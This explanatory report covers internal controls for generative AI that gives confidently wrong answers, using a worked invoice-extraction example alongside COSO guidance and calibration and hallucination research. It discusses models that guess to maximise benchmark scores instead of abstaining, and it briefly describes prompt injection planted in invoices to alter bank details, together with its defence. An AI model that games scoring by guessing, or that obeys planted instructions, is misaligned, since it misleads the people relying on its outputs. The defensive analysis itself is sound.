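# Designing controls for generative AI that can be confidently wrong

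## Why ordinary controls miss generative AI errors

Internal control is the set of rules, checks and restrictions an organisation uses to keep its operations, financial reporting and legal compliance reliable. Many software checks date from when software followed fixed rules, but generative AI, which produces new text, images or code on request, works differently. Organisations use it to read invoices, summarise contracts, match payments and draft letters, and a wrong output can look exactly like a right one.

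A language model, the kind of generative model most common in office work, writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text until it can compute how probable each possible next fragment is. The software picks one of the probable fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. When a user supplies an invoice and asks for the total, the model produces the digits the same way. They are usually right, because the figure printed on the invoice makes the correct digits by far the most probable, but wrong digits appear in the same format and tone. A confident error is a wrong output with no usable sign of doubt, either in its wording or in any score attached to it. Measured rates of such errors vary with the model and the task.

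A control is a rule, check or restriction that prevents, detects or corrects an error. In a payments department, a preventive control might block payments to any supplier missing from the approved list. A detective control might have a clerk compare the month's payments with the suppliers' own statements. A corrective control repairs the damage, for example by having staff recover an overpayment and amend the record. Prevention and detection both depend on a visible difference between a faulty item and a sound one, and correction can't begin until somebody finds the fault. A confident error looks the same as a correct answer, so a control can't distinguish them without information from another source.

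Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and uses a model to extract the amount due and the payment terms, meaning the deadline and any discount for early payment. The values go straight into the payment system. On 3% of the invoices, or 300 a month, the model gets at least one of the two wrong. For example, it records a $1,480 invoice as $1,840 and omits another invoice's 2% discount for payment within ten days. All figures in this example, here and later in the report, are invented and don't describe any real model's performance.

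### What controls over rule-based software assume

The company might previously have done this job with rule-based software, in which a programmer had written an instruction for each supplier, such as "find the words 'Total due' and take the number to their right". Controls over such software assume that the same input gives the same output, that a test passed once stays valid, that errors show up as exceptions (items the software rejects and queues for a person), and that nothing changes without a change request (a formal application to alter a system). People seldom write these assumptions down. None holds perfectly even for rule-based software, but they hold well enough for a company to build its checks on them.

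A rule gives the same result every time it is applied to the same invoice, so one test shows how the program treats that invoice. A generative model picks among probable continuations, often with a deliberate element of chance, so it can answer the same request differently on different occasions. If it reads a smudged total correctly in 95 runs out of 100, a tester who runs it once will most likely record a pass. Operators can reduce the element of chance, which makes answers repeat much more often, but the repeated answer can still be wrong. Next month's invoice from the same supplier is also a new input, with another date, other line items and perhaps a stamp across one corner, any of which can change whether the model reads it correctly. Errors therefore tend to scatter. When a faulty rule misreads every invoice with a particular layout, one complaint from the supplier can lead investigators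 to the whole batch. A model may misread only one invoice in forty, and a complaint about that invoice may not help anyone find the other errors.

Scattered errors also weaken the acceptance test, which a system must pass before it goes into use. A few invoices per layout are enough to test the rule-based program, because the rule treats all invoices of that layout alike. Testing a model only gives an estimate of its error rate, and a small test gives a poor estimate. If the true rate is 3% and errors are independent, the chance that a model processes 50 randomly chosen invoices correctly is 0.97^50, or about 22%. More than one in five teams running this test would see a perfect score and release a model that makes 300 errors a month.

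Even a good accuracy estimate applies only to the kinds of documents tested. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a body that sets standards for internal control, includes the case of a legal team that used a model to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Accuracy was high on clean PDF files but dropped sharply on scanned faxes, so a test on clean files alone would have missed the problem.

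Waiting for exceptions is probably the most dangerous habit to carry over from rule-based systems. When a supplier redesigns its invoice and "Total due" becomes "Amount payable", a rule that searches for the old label finds nothing, and the invoice goes to a queue for a person to review. Staff learn to treat a short queue as a sign that the system is working. A generative model given the same invoice will typically return a well-formed amount, whether or not it is correct. If it returns $1,840, that is a valid number, the supplier is on the approved list and the date is in range, so the payment goes out even if the amount is wrong. COSO describes a marketing team whose summaries of competitors' activity drew on several data feeds. One feed stopped updating after its vendor changed the interface, and the system kept producing summaries that left out a major competitor's new product.

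Some ordinary controls still catch generative AI errors. In another of COSO's cases, an accounting team used a model to record expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the model failed to record the monthly amounts. Month-end variance analysis, which compares actual figures with expected ones and long predates generative AI, caught the omission, but late. The closing of the books took longer, and the error contributed to an adjustment the following month. The control worked because it compared the output with something outside the model, while the controls that fail rely on the software to report a problem.

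Change control can also miss errors, because it relies on a program staying the same until someone requests a change, tests it and gets approval. A company that rents its model from a vendor cannot count on this. The vendor may update the model on its own schedule, and COSO warns that such changes sometimes come without visible notice. The legal team's vendor updated the component that turns scanned pages into text, and performance got worse. Quarterly monitoring flagged the decline, and the team returned to the earlier version within 24 hours, but a quarterly check can leave an update undiscovered for up to three months. If an update raised the invoice model's error rate from 3% to 5%, an extra 200 invoices a month would go wrong with no entry in the company's own change log. Staff can also change a model's behaviour with edits that look too small for a change request, such as rewording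 a prompt (the written instruction to the model), so more settings need formal approval than in ordinary software.

### COSO's guidance of February 2026

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint initiative of five professional associations in accounting, auditing and finance, and dates from 1985. Its 2013 *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* divides internal control into five components (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, monitoring) and 17 principles. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* calls this framework the most commonly used for evaluating internal control over financial reporting. COSO released its guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026. Accounting professors Scott Emett, Marc Eulerich and David Wood wrote it with Jason Guthrie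 of the audit firm EY and Jason Pikoos of Meta.

COSO keeps the components and principles of its 2013 internal control framework and applies them to eight types of task, which it calls capability types: extracting data; transforming and combining it; processing and reconciling transactions; running multi-step workflows; producing forecasts and judgments; monitoring for anomalies; retrieving and summarising knowledge; and working with people through a chat interface. Reading values from an invoice is data extraction, but it becomes transaction processing once those values trigger payments. COSO sorts by task because product names change too fast to organise controls around, and because the sequence of tasks shows where an error enters and how far it can spread.

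COSO then lists five characteristics of generative AI that should guide the design of any control:

1. It works by probabilities and can be wrong while sounding sure. A control should treat each output as a claim that still needs validation, and not as an established fact.
2. It is dynamic. Models, prompts and data sources change often, so risk assessment, change control and monitoring should run continuously or close to it.
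3. It scales easily, and its errors scale with it. Controls should keep small errors from spreading into systemic ones.
4. It has a low barrier to entry. Controls should govern who may build, deploy and use it.
5. It can help to govern itself, for instance when a company compares the outputs of several independent models.

The demand for validation matters most because it reverses the usual burden of proof. With rule-based software, a value in the system counts as correct until something suggests otherwise. Under COSO's approach, the extracted figure of $1,840 is a claim about a document, and the company needs some evidence for it beyond the model's output. COSO wants human corroboration to be proportionate to the risk. Having a person fully check every claim across 10,000 invoices a month would undo much of the saving, so the designer has to decide what evidence each claim needs.

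COSO repeatedly recommends confidence thresholds, for both extraction and automatic posting. Outputs that score above a set value go through, and people review the rest. This fits a little awkwardly with the guidance's own premise that generative AI can be confidently wrong, because a threshold catches an error only if the score drops when the model is wrong. In its invoice-extraction example, COSO combines thresholds with human review of new invoice templates, monthly accuracy samples and agreed service levels for the exceptions queue. Of these controls, only the monthly sample could catch a confident error on a familiar template, and only if it included that invoice.

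Generative AI needs more than the controls used for robotic process automation, the subject of earlier COSO guidance. Robotic process automation uses programs that imitate a person's actions on screen, such as copying a number from one form to another. These programs may contain if-then logic, but they do not learn or produce anything that a programmer has not specified. Showing that the right script ran on the right data with the right permissions is therefore most of what is needed to show that the copied number is right. A generative model, however, can misread the number even when the approved version runs with the approved prompt. For this reason, COSO asks for controls that cover transparency, validation and ethical safeguards as well as accurate execution.

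"Control failure" also needs a new definition. A rule-based program that misreads invoices has a defect that someone can fix, but a model with a 3% error rate may be working as well as it ever will. COSO expects organisations to move from a single pass-or-fail test towards tolerance ranges on several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage and bias. The invoice team would then have to state in advance how many wrong payments it accepts each month, and of what size, a decision that a pass-or-fail test let it avoid. Deloitte, which sells audit and AI services, describes the same shift as a move from point-in-time assurance to continuous monitoring. It advises companies to treat COSO's guidance as an extension of the 2013 framework, not as a rulebook. The cases in the guidance are anonymous and include no error rates, so they illustrate how errors can slip through but are not evidence of how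 often they do.

### Who else asks for such controls

Other bodies ask for similar controls but mostly don't require them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and a profile for generative AI in July 2024; in mid-2026 it was revising the framework and still listed the profile. Leung (2026), in *NIST AI 600-1*, counts twelve risk categories in the profile, including confabulation, the profile's term for false content that a model states with confidence. US banking supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and sets no enforceable standards. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative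 models are still subject to banks' general risk-management expectations. The agencies also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026. In November, the OCC released *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for federal examiners named after the agency's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance covers other models. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new obligations for banks. However, the framework lists non-determinism and continuously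 updated models among the reasons to adapt how a bank validates and monitors these systems.

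## How often models are wrong while sounding sure

A wrong output counts as a confident error only if it carries no usable sign of doubt. A sign is usable only if it appears more often on wrong outputs than on right ones, and if somebody can see it before the output takes effect. If a model adds "please verify this figure" to every invoice, the warning appears on the $1,840 it misread but also on thousands of amounts it read correctly, so it doesn't help a clerk decide which invoice to check. The number of confident errors therefore depends partly on which signal the organisation looks at.

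### Four signals called confidence

Researchers and vendors use the word "confidence" for at least four different things:

1. Assertive wording. An answer can be plain ("The total is $1,840") or hedged ("The total might be $1,840").
2. A stated percentage. The user asks how likely the answer is to be right, and the model writes a number, producing it the same way as any other text.
3. Token probabilities. These are the probabilities that the software computes for each possible next word fragment, or token. They exist inside every language model, but some services don't pass them on to customers.
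4. Agreement across repeated answers. The software asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers match in meaning.

None of these directly measures truth. For example, a model that mistakes a smudged 4 for an 8 may assign the 8 a probability of 99%.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can also differ for the same answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but got 57.2% right. Its token probabilities were more informative than its stated percentages.

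### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct. If scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs scored 90% are correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

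Suppose the invoice model reads 97 of 100 invoices correctly, and the company can choose among three invented ways of scoring them.

| Scoring method | Score on the 97 correct invoices | Scores on the 3 wrong invoices | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% each | 97%, 97%, 97% | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 70% each | 60%, 60%, 60% | No | 1 |
| C | 70% each | 60%, 60%, 70% | No | 0.83 |

Method A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the three errors. Method B's percentages are misleading, but a clerk could find all three errors by opening only the invoices scored 60%, and every invoice opened would contain an error. Method C has a respectable AUROC, but it gives one error the same score as a correct reading, which makes it a confident error for anyone relying on that score.

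Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair, because a vendor can rescale the scores until they match the observed accuracy. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve discrimination. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option factual questions, and it answered 63.7% correctly. Its unscaled token probabilities were far too high. After rescaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 4.6 percentage points, and AUROC was 0.90. The confidence the model stated in words discriminated less well. Multiple choice is a favourable case for token probabilities, because the whole answer is a single digit. An invoice amount takes several tokens, and the company also needs the payment terms to be right.

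In Cacioli's test, AUROC was 0.554 for the model's stated percentages and 0.701 for a measure of how widely it spread its probability over possible first tokens. Cacioli then tried to train the model to state better percentages. The planned training made them worse because nearly all the examples carried high confidence. An exploratory second version added low-confidence examples and raised AUROC to 0.774. However, the retrained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, its "95%" answers were right only 77.1% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions fell to 49.7%. This was one small model, but the results suggest that useful stated percentages require deliberate training, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

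Even if a model is as well calibrated as its vendor claims, it may still make many errors, and its confidence scores may not help users find them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, also explain why a model so often answers when "I don't know" would be better. Part of their explanation is pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training data, but a stranger's birthday doesn't, so a model that has seen it once or never can only produce a plausible date. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that the rate of false answers after pretraining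 is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if all its training data were true.

Reading an invoice is easier in this respect, because the correct total is on the page. But if the supplier left out the payment terms, the model may still write "30 days" because that text is very probable.

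Later training can reduce such errors, but the way developers score models can encourage guessing. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam. Most tests of AI models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so the best strategy is to answer every question.

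Now suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points. The expected score of a guess with probability *p* of being right becomes *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A guess with a 60% chance of being right therefore has a positive expected score only if *L* is less than 1.5.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right |
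|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Developers use test scores to choose among methods and versions, so a version that guesses has an advantage over one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate by this measure, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

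The researchers included the scoring rule in every question they gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. For the invoice team, this means an instruction such as "leave the field blank unless you are sure" will probably remove some errors but can't serve as the only safeguard.

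Letting a model abstain can also reduce its correct answers. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option to decline, its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of the questions to 13.4%, but its correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%, even though every question had a correct option. In an office, people would have to handle everything the model declined.

The arithmetic holds for any test-taker that tries to maximise its score. It is harder to establish whether scoring is the main reason a particular model guesses. The experiments demonstrate overconfidence and show that a different scoring rule would favour more cautious systems, but they don't identify what in training causes models to guess.

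### Reading a published hallucination rate

Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from a company that tests AI models independently, covers factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It reports three numbers for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, subtracts for wrong ones and leaves refusals unpenalised, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.
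- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, meaning wrong answers, partial answers and refusals together.

Claude Fable 5.2, made by Anthropic, has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference between those figures implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. Since 21% of its responses are not correct, its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57%. When Fable 5.2 does not produce the right answer, then, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines or answers in part. Reading the 57% as the share of all its answers that are wrong would overstate its errors almost fivefold.

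Two Gemini 4 models from Google, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. The rate is calculated only over responses that aren't correct, so at most about 4% of all their responses are wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B comes next with 8%. A model can reach a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy.

A model can have a much lower hallucination rate than another and still give more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 1. Its hallucination rate is 80%, because it gave a wrong answer to 4 of the 5 questions it didn't get right. A second model gets 20 right, 8 wrong and declines 72, so its rate is 10% (8 of 80). A company that wants to know how many wrong values will enter its payment system needs wrong answers as a share of all outputs. The hallucination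 rate is more useful for predicting whether the model will leave a field blank when the information is missing.

Neither figure applies directly to invoices. The test measures recall of facts. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, it also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The three measures count a hedged wrong answer the same as an assertive one, so they can't show how many errors sounded sure.

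### Whether the wording gives an error away

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, examined the wording of models' answers directly. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any responses, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a complete version and one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters recorded any hedging that the models produced without being asked to express confidence.

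The models didn't hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. They hedged more often in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), but the difference was too small to be of much use. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, about the same as the stated percentages in Cacioli's test.

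When questions left out the person or thing they referred to, the models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of them and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time for incomplete questions and 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Unhedged errors therefore made up about 38% of answers to incomplete questions and 30% of answers to complete ones. The models mentioned the missing context or stated which person or thing they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions.

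Business requests are often incomplete in the same way. If an invoice shows a subtotal, a total and a balance after a deposit, a request for "the amount" doesn't specify which one. A model might ask which figure the company wants, but judging by these five models, it would more often pick one and present it like any other value.

The study's error rates are higher than a company should expect because some questions were designed to mislead, 14 of the 142 referred to answer options that the models never saw, and the models ran at the lowest reasoning settings available. "Unhedged" is a broad category that includes plain statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words like "definitely". Confident errors were more typically ordinary sentences that looked like most correct answers.

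### Errors on facts the model knows

Token probabilities and agreement often work better than wording, but Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for cases in which these signals fail. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked again with different introductory text, such as a request to be accurate, and collected the facts that the model now got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. With realistic introductions, the three main models in the study got about 4% to 11% of known facts wrong.

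The researchers measured certainty on these errors in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were still rated as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Even with repeated answers, semantic entropy rated 22.8% of the errors on one question set and 31.2% on another as certain for the version of Mistral's 7B model trained to follow instructions.

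These percentages are shares of the errors on known facts, not of all answers. Errors rated as certain occurred on at most a few percent of the known facts. The models are also older and much smaller than today's leading ones. Within the range tested, though, a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was about as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion. Training the models to follow instructions made them more certain of their errors. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 before that training, and about 20% had one of at least 0.9 after it.

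Checking whether answers agree has similar results with larger models. Kalai and colleagues had the four models from their scoring experiment answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers conflicted. Based on their published scores, wrong answers fell from between 28% and 47% of questions to between 9% and 20%, while accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points. That is a large improvement for one extra answer and a comparison, but on 9% to 20% of questions the model's second answer still agreed with a wrong first answer.

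Some published results for agreement look much better than this, so buyers should check how the researchers measured it. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers, but measures agreement by counting how many of the ten match the answer key, which a company processing new invoices doesn't have.

### Whether better models make the assumption obsolete

Much of this evidence comes from older models, and the trend supports the view that controls for confident errors will soon be unnecessary. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early language models. The Gemini 4 results show that a model can be wrong on no more than about 4% of difficult questions when it is free to decline. On a simple task such as reading a clean, typed invoice, a current model may well make far fewer errors than the 3% in the running example.

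A more knowledgeable model still can't supply an answer that isn't available, such as payment terms that a supplier never wrote down. It should leave the field blank or ask a question, but the 57% figure for Fable 5.2 shows that even the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience often answers when it should decline.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right information. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families on questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer. One question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because short distances are associated with it, although the car has to be there. On 500 such everyday questions, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for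 DeepSeek. In a companion test on telling similar scientists apart, many errors remained even when the model correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact. The researchers designed the questions to provoke such mistakes and switched off web search, so the rates are not typical of office work. But the same kind of mistake could easily occur there. For example, an invoice may print a large "Total" above a small line reading "less deposit paid", and a model can read both correctly and still return the wrong amount due.

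The number of outputs also matters. If a better model cut the hypothetical error rate from 3% to 0.3%, the company would still have 30 wrong invoices among 10,000 each month. Those errors would also be harder to find, because a random sample of 50 invoices would contain no errors 86% of the time, compared with 22% at the old rate, and rare errors may make human reviewers less watchful. A lower error rate justifies fewer or cheaper checks, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors are easier to see.

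A company can measure how often a model is confidently wrong on its own task. Suppose the invoice team checks 1,000 randomly chosen invoices by hand and finds 30 errors, of which 18 have noticeably low confidence scores and 12 have scores typical of correct readings. The estimated rate of confident errors is then 1.2%, or about 120 invoices a month. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 cases, but unlike a public benchmark, it describes the company's own documents.

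## Deciding what the model may be used for

The company has to decide task by task whether the invoice team should use the model, because the harm from an estimated 120 confident errors a month depends on how the output is used. Errors that hardly matter in an internal spending report can be expensive in a payment run. A use-case boundary is the stated and enforced limit on what a model may be asked, what it may see and what it may do. The invoice team's boundary might let the model read typed invoices and propose an amount and payment terms, but never let it change a supplier's bank details.

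COSO recommends setting objectives, boundaries and success criteria for each use case, and recording its intended users and any legal or contractual requirements. It also recommends an inventory that lists each use case's owner, data sources, model and importance. In one sample entry, COSO rates invoice extraction as moderately critical but doesn't explain why. A company would have to work out its own rating from the consequences of errors.

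An acceptable-use policy is broader than a boundary. It applies to everyone in the organisation and covers matters such as which data staff may not enter and which uses are unfair or illegal. An employee could follow the whole policy and still ask the invoice model to interpret a disputed delivery contract, a task nobody has tested. A content filter is narrower, as it is software that blocks certain words, topics or types of data in requests or answers. It might stop an insult or a bank account number, but it would not stop the model from answering "$1,840" when the invoice says $1,480, because the wrong figure contains nothing objectionable.

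### What an error costs

COSO advises organisations choosing controls to consider the effect of an error, how fast the harm can spread and how hard the error is to detect. Singapore's guidance on AI agents, systems that can take actions such as making a payment, uses similar risk factors. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists them as tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, whether actions can be reversed and the complexity of the task.

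An error can cost much less if it can be reversed. If the model reads $1,480 as $1,840, the company overpays by $360. Suppose sorting out an overpayment takes $20 of staff time, and the company recovers only half of its overpayments. The expected loss is then $20 + 0.5 × $360, or $200. If suppliers always returned the money, it would be $20. An email that reveals confidential prices can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

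A supplier that is underpaid will probably complain within weeks, but one that is overpaid may not. For example, if the model omits an early-payment discount, the buyer pays too much and the supplier has little reason to mention it. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how many errors the model makes in the supplier's favour.

One wrong output can affect many transactions. COSO describes a procurement team that used generative AI to extract discount terms from supplier contracts. The tool misread unfamiliar phrasing in a new template as "no discount". If a company stored that answer as the supplier's standard terms, it would lose the discount on every later invoice. A 2% discount on a $1,480 invoice is $29.60, so losing it on ten such invoices a month for six months would cost $1,776. The procurement team now flags new templates automatically and checks extraction accuracy across all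 active suppliers every quarter.

### When a check pays for itself

These costs make it possible to estimate whether checking an output is worthwhile. Let *p* be the error rate, *d* the share of errors that the check catches, *L* the loss from each missed error and *c* the cost of one check. On average, a check prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*.

The invoice model has a 3% error rate. Suppose a clerk can check an invoice for $2 and catches 70% of the errors. If a missed error costs $200, each check prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 0.7 × $200 = $4.20, so checking is worthwhile. Over 10,000 invoices, the company spends $20,000 to prevent $42,000 in losses. If the model only assigns invoices to categories for an internal report, a missed error might cost $5. A check then prevents an average loss of about 10 cents, and the company should skip it. Checking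 breaks even when a missed error costs about $95.

The company could also have clerks enter the invoices by hand, at $5 each. The table compares the average cost per invoice, including losses from errors but not the model's running costs.

| Loss per missed error | Model without checks | Model with checks | Manual work with no errors | Manual work with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.15 | $2.05 | $5.00 | $5.05 |
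| $200 | $6.00 | $3.80 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| $400 | $12.00 | $5.60 | $5.00 | $9.00 |

At $200 per error, the checked model is cheaper than manual work even if the clerks never make a mistake. At $400, it costs 60 cents more than flawless manual work, but it is still cheaper if the clerks get more than 0.15% of invoices wrong. A company that has never measured its clerks' error rate can't make this comparison properly.

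The result is also sensitive to *d*, which is hard to estimate for errors that look like correct answers. If the clerk catches only 30% of these errors, at $200 each, a check prevents a loss of $1.80 on average, less than the $2 it costs. An average *p* can also mislead, because accuracy varies between document types. If the model gets 1% of typed invoices and 10% of scanned ones wrong, a $2 check prevents a loss of $14 on a scan but only $1.40 on a typed invoice, so the clerk should check only the scans. The formula also ignores correct values that the clerk changes by mistake.

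For some tasks, checking the model's answer takes almost as long as doing the work. A clerk can compare an invoice total with the page in seconds, but a lawyer has to read a whole 60-page contract to confirm that a summary has left out nothing important. If the model quotes a termination clause and gives the page number, the lawyer can verify the quotation quickly, but confirming that the contract has no such clause requires a full reading. A sensible boundary might allow the model to quote clauses with page numbers and prohibit staff from relying on its claims that a clause is absent.

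COSO wants organisations to ask first whether they need generative AI at all, because rule-based automation or traditional machine learning is sometimes more reliable. For example, some suppliers may send electronic invoices with the total in a labelled data field, which ordinary software can copy. If 4,000 of the 10,000 invoices arrive this way, the model only has to read 6,000. Errors may fall by much less than 40%, though, because the electronic invoices were probably the easy ones.

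### Rare but very large losses

The formula works for frequent, moderate losses, but relying on it can be dangerous when a very rare error could ruin the company. Suppose that on one invoice in a million the model drops a decimal point, and the company pays $1,000,000 instead of $10,000 to a supplier that then goes bankrupt. The average loss is about $1 per invoice. A $2 check that catches 70% of such errors saves about 70 cents, so on this risk alone it doesn't pay. But the company processes 120,000 invoices a year, so it has about an 11% chance of making at least one such payment each year. If a loss of that size would put it out of business, the average loss is the wrong basis for deciding whether to add the check.

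An ordinary test also can't verify the one-in-a-million figure. If the team checks 1,000 invoices and finds no such error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times higher.

A cap works even if the company doesn't know the model's error rate. The payment system can hold every payment above $20,000 until a person approves it, whatever the model returns. If 100 invoices a month exceed the cap, the company can spend $20 checking each one. That totals $2,000, a tenth of the cost of checking all 10,000 invoices at $2 each. The company also needs a daily limit on total payments, because a repeated fault could send out many payments just below the cap.

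A cap works when the loss rises with a number the software can measure. A leaked medical record or a missed court deadline has no such number, so a company may have to prohibit uses that could cause either one. The same applies to changing a supplier's bank details, because one wrong change can divert every later payment.

### Enforcing the boundary

Putting a boundary in the prompt, for example "only process invoices", is the easiest way to state it but the weakest way to enforce it, because the model may not follow the instruction. An outsider may also try to override it with a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document for the model to treat as a command. Limits are more reliable in the software around the model, which controls what reaches the model and what its output can change.

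COSO's example of a clause-extraction assistant has several limits of this kind. The assistant pulls key clauses out of contracts, and the legal department that sponsors it restricts its inputs to approved classes of document. All users must complete a training checklist before release. To add a new type of clause, the department first runs a side-by-side pilot test, and the assistant's owner reviews the results. The assistant's permitted use can therefore expand only to types of clause that have been tested. COSO gives no results for the assistant, so the example illustrates a design without showing that it works.

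If a model may be used only on certain documents, the system needs a way to recognise them. The legal team whose extractor struggled with scanned faxes added a classifier, software that sorts documents by type, and sent the faxes with low confidence scores to people. A classifier can make mistakes, so the team still has to test it on documents that should be rejected.

For the invoice model, the limits might look like this:

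| Limit | How the company enforces it |
|---|---|
| Permitted documents | A classifier passes on supplier invoices and sends contracts, statements and unreadable scans to a clerk. |
| Read-only access | The model's account can read invoices and the supplier list but can't edit either. |
| Spending limits | The payment system holds single payments above $20,000 and stops paying automatically once the daily limit is reached. |
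| Out-of-scope questions | Staff upload an invoice through a form with no box for other questions. |
| Missing information | The payment-terms field accepts "not stated", which prompts a clerk to ask the supplier. |

Read-only access protects against fraud as well as honest mistakes. If a fraudster plants an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details, the model may try to do so, but its account doesn't have permission to make the change. The UK Government's *AI Playbook Posters* include a similar rule that tools should have access only to the data they need for the task. Singapore's framework, as Mondaq describes it, applies the same limit to an agent's tools as well as its data.

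The "not stated" option is easy to overlook. If the form requires a number of days, the model has to supply one even when the invoice gives no terms, so the form causes a confident error. The software should also check for missing information where it can, since the model may not request it.

A form can't limit what users ask a chat assistant, so the assistant needs a step that recognises out-of-scope questions and refuses them or passes them to a person. If the approved tool refuses too many reasonable requests, staff may start using tools the company doesn't know about. COSO calls this "shadow AI" and suggests regular scans or surveys to find it. A record of refused requests would help the owner see which uses to test next.

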